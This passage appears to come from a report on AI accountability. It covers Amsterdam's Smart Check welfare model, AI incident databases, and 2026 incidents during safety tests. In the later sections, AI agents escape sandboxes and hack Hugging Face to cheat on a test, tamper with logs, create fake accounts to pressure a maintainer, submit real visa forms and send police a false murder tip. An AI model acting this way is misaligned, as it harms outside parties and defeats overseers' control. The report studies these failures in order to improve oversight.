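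| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more for men | About 20% more accurate in internal tests |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women | More people flagged; no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones |

The bias had reversed, and nobody has fully explained why. Some of it might have been chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags among the 800 women. Even with no underlying bias, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six, so a pilot of this size might not settle the question. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months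 of testing.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the 0.56 threshold was too low, since investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold, which would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily the difference between groups.

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than it looks in the table. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, "no better than caseworkers" compares the model with caseworkers' earlier screening of different applicants.

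In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the public could find out

Amsterdam had submitted its register entry in the spring of 2023, after the reweighting and before the pilot's results. The entry gives the data sources and human checks, and names several impact assessments, including one for privacy and one for human rights. It gives a web address for the privacy assessment but not the human rights one.

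The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and has marked the system "out of use". But it still claims there that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks applications better than staff do. The entry includes no pilot results. Someone who relied on the register would learn that Smart Check had ended but would probably think it had succeeded. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article for Dutch local government staff, reports that incomplete entries are a wider problem in the register.

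Another public page, Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, also doesn't mention that the council advised the city to stop. It presents Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input".

The fuller record exists because journalists asked for it and the city was unusually willing to help. Amsterdam handed over code and documents immediately after a public records request in January 2023. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data on individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This arrangement required some trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences didn't change the overall findings.

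### Did the tools work?

One reading is that they did. The city tested its model, found bias, tried to fix it, checked the fix on a limited number of real cases, and stopped when the fix failed. Test results led to action twice, first to the reweighting and then to the cancellation. Few of the organisations in earlier sections could name a system they had abandoned because of a test.

On this reading, the power to halt a project belongs with an official who sees the results and has to answer for them. Groot Wassink later told the city council that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, since the alderman expected elected politicians to question him and acted accordingly.

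But the city seems to have had no rule about which results would end the pilot. The project's managers saw the same results and wanted another year. A different alderman, or one with a friendlier city council, might have agreed with them.

On the other reading, the tools failed, because the city ran the pilot even though the people Smart Check would score had advised it to stop more than a year earlier. Some applicants then faced a risk of needless investigation, and the city spent money that could have paid for staff to help them. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. If this reading is right, affected people need some power to halt a project before it reaches them, not just the right to give advice that officials must consider.

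This reading has a difficulty too, because cancelling Smart Check didn't give anyone a fair system. Applicants went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision" for that reason. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A council with a veto could have blocked the model, but the veto wouldn't have made anyone repair the process the model was meant to replace.

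De Koning also doubted that the council would have accepted any version of Smart Check. He may be right, but that is a weak argument against the council's advice. The council mainly objected to scoring every applicant in order to catch a few, and no bias test could resolve that objection. The pilot on 1,600 live applications could show whether the model was accurate and even-handed, but the city didn't need it to decide whether to profile applicants at all.

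### Who should be able to stop a project

A veto for the Participation Council would have given 15 people appointed by the city executive the final say over a service for about 35,000 welfare recipients. A more modest rule would have required the elected city council to consider the Participation Council's objection and vote before the pilot could begin. But the city council's members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

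The assessment itself could also contain a stopping rule. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) proposes a questionnaire in which some answers carry the instruction "STOP". One question is whether people the system could harm will know they are dealing with it and be able to give informed consent. A team that answers "no" or "unsure" has to resolve the problem before continuing. A rule like this relies less on the judgement of the person in charge, though the project team would still answer the questions.

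Courts can halt a system against a government's wishes. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. But a court can act only after someone brings a case, usually when the system or its legal basis already exists.

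In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and urged agencies to stop without waiting for one, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, an article for a Dutch public administration magazine. A ban would have ruled out Smart Check in 2019, before the city spent anything on it. It would also rule out any future model that turned out to be fairer than caseworkers.

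Amsterdam has since replaced the Participation Council without giving its successor more power. In January 2024, two months after the pilot's cancellation, the city council repealed the ordinance behind the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that had found the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal document doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, the city council adopted the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), which created a new advisory council of 6 to 12 members. Former members of the old one can't join, which the city says is to give other people a turn. The executive must again weigh the new council's advice "expressly" if it arrives on time.

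## Public databases of AI incidents

Amsterdam's officials tested Smart Check for bias against migrants because they had learned from national scandals what harm such bias could do. Most AI failures are less well known, and several public databases collect them so that people who build, test or assess a system can look up what went wrong with similar ones. Finding out how many entries these databases hold is much easier than finding out whether anyone uses them this way.

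### Four databases

The AI Incident Database is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news article, court document or official notice, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a *report*, the source document, from an *incident*, the editors' short account of the event. Ten articles about one crash count as ten reports and one incident, and a later lawsuit over the crash adds an eleventh report. Incident numbers had reached 1828 by 16 November 2026, but the database probably holds slightly fewer incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

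The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file to check whether it is new.

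The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 entries on 2 December 2026, some 480 more than in mid-November. Part of the growth may come from duplicates, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also has human editors and accepts public submissions. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes automated systems that may not use AI. MIT's AI Incident Tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own, so it lacks any incidents that database's editors missed.

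| Database | Who finds and sorts events | Events that harmed nobody | Main labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits; editors decide | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm | Developer, deployer, harmed parties, system |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Included as "hazards" | Type and severity of harm, people affected, country |
| AIAAIC repository | The public submits; editors decide | Included if the event could have caused harm | Risk, harm, sector, system |
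| MIT tracker | MIT relabels the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | Cause, type of risk, severity |

### From a court filing to Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The motion contained AI-generated legal errors. Atherton and McGregor use the filing as an example throughout their guide, so readers can follow the editors' decisions.

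To record an incident, the database's editors first need an event that caused harm. Under their guide, if a lawyer's AI tool invents a citation and a colleague catches it in the draft, that is a product error. If the firm files the motion with the false citation on 9 April, the filing is the incident, because the court and the other parties now have to deal with it. The incident is dated 9 April even if newspapers notice it later. The editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, the event doesn't belong in the database.

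An incident's title has to match the evidence. In the database's August list, the firm "reportedly" filed the motion, while the example title in the October guide states without a hedge that the motion contained AI-generated errors. Editors may drop the hedge when an institution admits an event or a court confirms it.

Finally, the editors label each specific name with a general class so that researchers can find similar cases. They put Sullivan & Cromwell under "law firms" and the parties to the case under "parties to legal proceedings". If nobody has disclosed which tool made the errors, the editors must leave out its developer and may not guess from the firm's list of clients.

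Incident 1558 would be hard to turn into a test because the submission form has no field for what the lawyers asked the tool to do, or for the checks that should have caught the errors.

### Does a near miss count?

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. AIAAIC uses "incident" for both actual and potential harm. Laws tend to define narrower classes of incident that must be reported, such as the European Union's "serious incident".

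Atherton and McGregor use an unusual definition of near harm. If a robot starts moving dangerously, the event counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. This keeps routine successes out of the database, but it also excludes cases where a single safeguard prevented an injury, which a safety engineer would want to know about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations define, monitor and report incidents, notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

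The OECD's software doesn't always follow the OECD's definitions. In November 2026 its monitor listed a scam in the Greek town of Kastoria, in which an AI-generated voice imitated an elderly couple's daughter. The mother noticed inconsistencies and locked the perpetrator in a room, and the couple lost no money. By the AI Incident Database's rules this looks like near harm. The OECD's software classified it as an incident because it involved "harm or attempted harm". The OECD's definition doesn't mention attempts, though one could argue that the couple suffered harm in the form of distress.

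An entry from 1 December is harder to defend. The software combined a British safety test, in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, with real breaches of Canadian government systems. It labelled the combination an incident with "realized harm", then listed the Canadian breach again separately. The same day's hazards included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, a kind of forecast that the AI Incident Database normally excludes. The monitor's total of 19,533 is therefore best read as a count of news stories about AI harm and worries about AI, after some grouping.

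### Sorting by cause and by harm

Editors can classify an event by why it happened or by what damage it did. Sidhu and colleagues describe two schemes of each kind.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme describes an incident's causes by recording the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault responsible. It marks each answer as known or potential. MIT's causal scheme records who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and when it arose.

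A framework from CSET classifies harm by whether it is tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, and by whether it has occurred or may still occur. MIT's other scheme divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The bankruptcy motion shows why it is useful to classify incidents by both harm and cause. It belongs with other burdens on courts when sorted by harm, and with a South African white paper that cited nonexistent sources when sorted by cause, because AI seems to have invented material in both documents. A judge may care most about the burden on courts, but someone designing a test needs to find incidents involving invented material.

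Public sources usually describe harm much better than cause. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit a stone wall. The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database filed under Incident 1825, gives the time as 11:31 and reports that none of the six passengers was hurt. It lists the cause as "Unknown". Unless somebody later adds the investigation's findings, a tester can't learn from the record whether the sensors, the steering software or something else was at fault.

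According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole AI Incident Database, so a chart of incidents by category covers only the labelled records. They don't mind having several schemes, since each serves a different purpose. They worry more about conflicting definitions, because legal duties depend on how terms are defined. Schemes based on technology also go out of date. One written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

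### Why the count can rise while AI gets safer

Aviation deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970 relative to the number of miles that passengers fly, as the AI Incident Database points out on its page about inclusion criteria. The incident databases can't make a similar calculation for AI, because they don't know how much people use it. What they can count is

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports.

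Take an invented chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations. The next year its developer halves that rate.

| | Conversations | Rate of harm | People harmed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Year 2, if use quadruples | 400 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2, if journalists pay more attention | 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 500 | 20% | 100 |

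Reports double in both versions of the second year, even though each conversation has become safer. In the version where press attention causes the increase, the number of people harmed has also halved. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which version happened, or rule out that the chatbot got worse.

The OECD notes on the front page of its AI incident monitor that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news. But a burst of articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower that share, even if AI had become no safer.

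Editors' choices affect the numbers too. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) and 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. This search recorded events that the foreign media had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Other small countries may have had just as many fake videos that no editor searched for.

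Each entry also counts as one incident, although the events vary enormously in size. Incident 1567 is a delivery robot crashing into a Chicago bus shelter, while Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

### A registry built for testers

To prevent a failure from happening again, a tester needs to know what triggered it, what the system had permission to do and what should have stopped it. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to record these details for AI agents, systems that act through tools, for example by running commands or sending email.

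A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing incident databases, found 602 candidates for the registry. Merging duplicates left 487 records, covering events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record has a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The registry includes security weaknesses that have harmed nobody, but keeps them separate from cases of real harm.

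Two cases from 2025 show the difference between actual harm and a demonstrated vulnerability. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed.

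| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that figure mostly reflects what people chose to publish. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the figure would have dropped to 27% with no change in the agents.

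Kumar and colleagues show that the same problem could mislead someone comparing types of agent. Among the generative systems that took the harmful or risky action themselves, 8% of the records for simple assistants involved real harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks, because more than half of the fully autonomous records came from real attacks or failures, while most of the assistants' records were weaknesses and demonstrations. When the researchers gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

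The registry's most useful result shows what one test, InjecAgent, leaves out. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases that combine 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks. In each case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the material a tool returns, and the test checks whether the agent obeys it. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their records and found that InjecAgent covered three of the registry's 12 categories of system. None of the cases resembled the 92 failures that had no attacker, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a customer's database when nobody is attacking it.

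InjecAgent was designed to study hidden instructions, so this gap isn't really a fault in it, but it is a problem for a company that runs InjecAgent and concludes that its agent is safe. To cover the gap, a tester could build a scenario from the Replit case. The tester would give an agent a practice database, announce a code freeze, assign a task that is easier to finish by breaking the freeze, and then check whether the data is intact. The tester could also vary the agent's permissions or make a command fail halfway.

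Kumar and colleagues write that they are using the registry to suggest scenarios for red teaming, but they haven't shown that the resulting tests find more problems or have led a developer to fix anything. The public sources also lacked many of the details they wanted. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed, and the agent's level of access to its tools is recorded as "unknown" in all 487. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

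### Do the records change anything?

There is little public evidence that incident records lead to new tests or revised assessments. The legal advice finding at DEF CON matched two entries in the AI Incident Database but apparently didn't come from them. Neither the US nor the Canadian rules for government AI require a new assessment after an incident.

The AI Incident Database's blog has a case study on using the database's records in governance work by matching incidents to uses of AI. In January 2026 the database's managers announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations, which get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. Compliance firms help companies manage risk, so the records may already inform unpublished assessments, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

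Sidhu and colleagues identify disagreement about the purpose of incident reports as a more basic obstacle. A report could contain enough detail to establish the cause, or it could simply alert someone who will investigate. News-based records mostly serve the second purpose. An assessor can learn from them that AI tools invent legal citations and that courts have had to deal with the results, which is enough to put the risk on a list. But designing a test usually requires logs and configuration details that only the developer or deployer has.

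### Reports from the people affected

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, consider this a lucky case because the problem affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots, so word of it spread. A fault that affects only people with a rare illness might never attract attention.

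Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel for each system where people affected by it can report bad experiences. The organisation in charge would decide in advance which patterns require action, then combine the reports and look for patterns. The proposal is modelled on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing them together.

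Limiting the reports to one system also makes it easier to supply the missing count of how often the system was used. Suppose a bank's loan algorithm handles 1,000 applications, 200 of them from a minority group, and 20 minority applicants and 20 others complain of unfair refusals. That is 10% of the minority applicants and 2.5% of the others, a fourfold difference. Minority applicants might be more likely to report the same treatment, but if they are at most twice as likely, they are still being treated unfairly at least twice as often. The conclusion depends on that assumption and on the complaints being accurate, but the assumption is explicit, so anyone can challenge it.

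A similar channel for Canadian visa applicants could have recorded each person's nationality and waiting time, which the Reddit posts gave only haphazardly.

Who receives the reports also matters. A developer can fix the system but may ignore embarrassing patterns. An outside group can go to the press or to court, but it knows less about the software and can't change it. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool is in between. It can warn its doctors that the tool makes mistakes with medication schedules, for example, and press the vendor to fix them. Dai and colleagues know of no reporting system in mainstream use for AI that fully meets their description.

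Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, suggests an anonymized reporting channel so that engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal. It also proposes setting up a database of AI systems before anything goes wrong. The US federal inventory already does something like this for government, though it doesn't record how often officials use the systems it lists.

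### When no developer is watching

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't withdraw downloaded copies or see what users do with them. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

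Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to a New York law that regulates developers of frontier models. The law defines these models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds miss smaller models that do risky things as agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include the firm that adapts an open model, the one that builds it into a product and the business that uses the product.

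This would help with ordinary failures. If a clinic's assistant runs on a modified open model and gives a patient the wrong dose, the clinic can report it even if the original developer doesn't know about it. It would help less with crime, since someone who releases a worm won't report it. Those reports have to come from victims and incident responders, who may be able to describe the damage without knowing which model was involved.

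Matias and Zhang add that companies may avoid reporting when it brings legal trouble, so they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest rules. They also warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator who asks an agent why it deleted a file therefore can't rely on the answer and needs independent logs from whoever was running the agent.

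## Incidents in 2026 that began as safety tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested acted on other people's computer systems, and developers had to work out what had happened from logs. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at these companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

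Red teamers normally record a failure as a finding. In the three cases below, the failure affected people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see their full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards on the models its customers use. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the open internet and away from other agents. But the agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

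OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

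The company's technical report and Hugging Face's own notice fill in the dates.

| 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, at around that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service; OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing | Security staff, whose leaders didn't realise what the agents' messages meant |
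| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account of the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack and published an account of it before the developer knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company didn't know which model had powered the attack. It had closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a downloadable Chinese model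 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

By late July, OpenAI had found activity on other companies' services and promised to "notify service owners directly", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on this test. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the test. Responders had correctly linked the activity to the test and to the agents' message board on 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, but the test continued.

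OpenAI has since changed how it handles the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It is also changing its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

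A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework. The proposal resembles a mandatory impact assessment, and its guidelines include a part on investigating incidents.

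### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

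According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the test involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI set limits on this work. It defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings. It could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they note every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Redwood Research discloses that they also edited emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Outsiders have therefore examined how the agents behaved, but they haven't checked OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings in May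 and June. That account is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

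Even a limited outside investigation can lead to the discovery of a missed incident, as one did at Anthropic. On 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. The scan had missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found them in August, while compiling material for METR's investigation of the incidents, and that they contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

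Public databases may not reflect such corrections. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers three organisations and the months from April to July, so it omits the January case.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's follow-up report from October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, states that no harm resulted.

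Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given this model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards for the test. The model therefore didn't escape from anything. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, and both organisations then investigated. In its October assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

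The institute also turned the incident into a new test by replaying the scenario with different instructions. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the software project was part of the exercise therefore probably doesn't explain the incident, and a clearer warning in the instructions would probably not have prevented it.

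Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also included more statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour under observation. Still, this is the clearest example so far of an incident leading to new tests. The institute could do this because it had run the original test and could recreate the scenario, whereas a reader of a public database usually has only a news story.

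### Visa forms and a false murder tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several more "unintended" actions by its models. In one test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

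It sent 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered, and Anthropic reported them to the government itself. The gap between May and August suggests that nobody noticed the first application in time to prevent the others.

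The other test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page had none. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

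The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The department still objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

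Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the problem. According to Hoefer's dates, the company detected the tip in late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police in early October and published its report on 9 October. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months.

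Anthropic investigated these events itself. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, where agents go online. Earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had paused outside security tests of unreleased models after the break-ins it disclosed in July, and had briefly paused its own.

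Haiku models are the smallest and cheapest in Anthropic's range, and filling in a web form takes no special skill. The tip therefore supports Matias and Zhang's argument that reporting rules shouldn't depend only on how much computing power went into a model.

### The federal practices of October 2026

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies published advice for companies that train and test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their document uses "super intelligence", the current administration's preferred term for AI.

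NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If a criminal tricks an agent into leaking data, that isn't a control incident, though it may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments on its own can cause a control incident without hacking anything.

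A *control near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions cover events at an earlier stage than most do. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if somebody suffers harm, whereas a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to get online on 8 May and failed, which was probably a control near miss. Agents succeeded on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that was probably a control incident.

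The false murder tip is harder to classify. Anthropic hadn't forbidden the model from submitting forms, but any reasonable operator would expect it not to give police false evidence, so the word "implicit" seems to cover it. Whether one message in a spam folder is "significant" is debatable. The agencies want companies to score incident severity, but they leave a common scale to future work.

The document sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation includes limiting what agents can reach, running drills and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Companies should also have both people and AI systems red-team the controls around their agents before relying on those controls. They should use AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. This restriction matters because, in OpenAI's case, the testing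 itself caused the harm.

After an incident, Hoefer recommends logs that are hard to tamper with, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and a report on the lessons. Companies should then strengthen their controls before restarting. Johnson adds that senior executives, once they know the risks, should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart.

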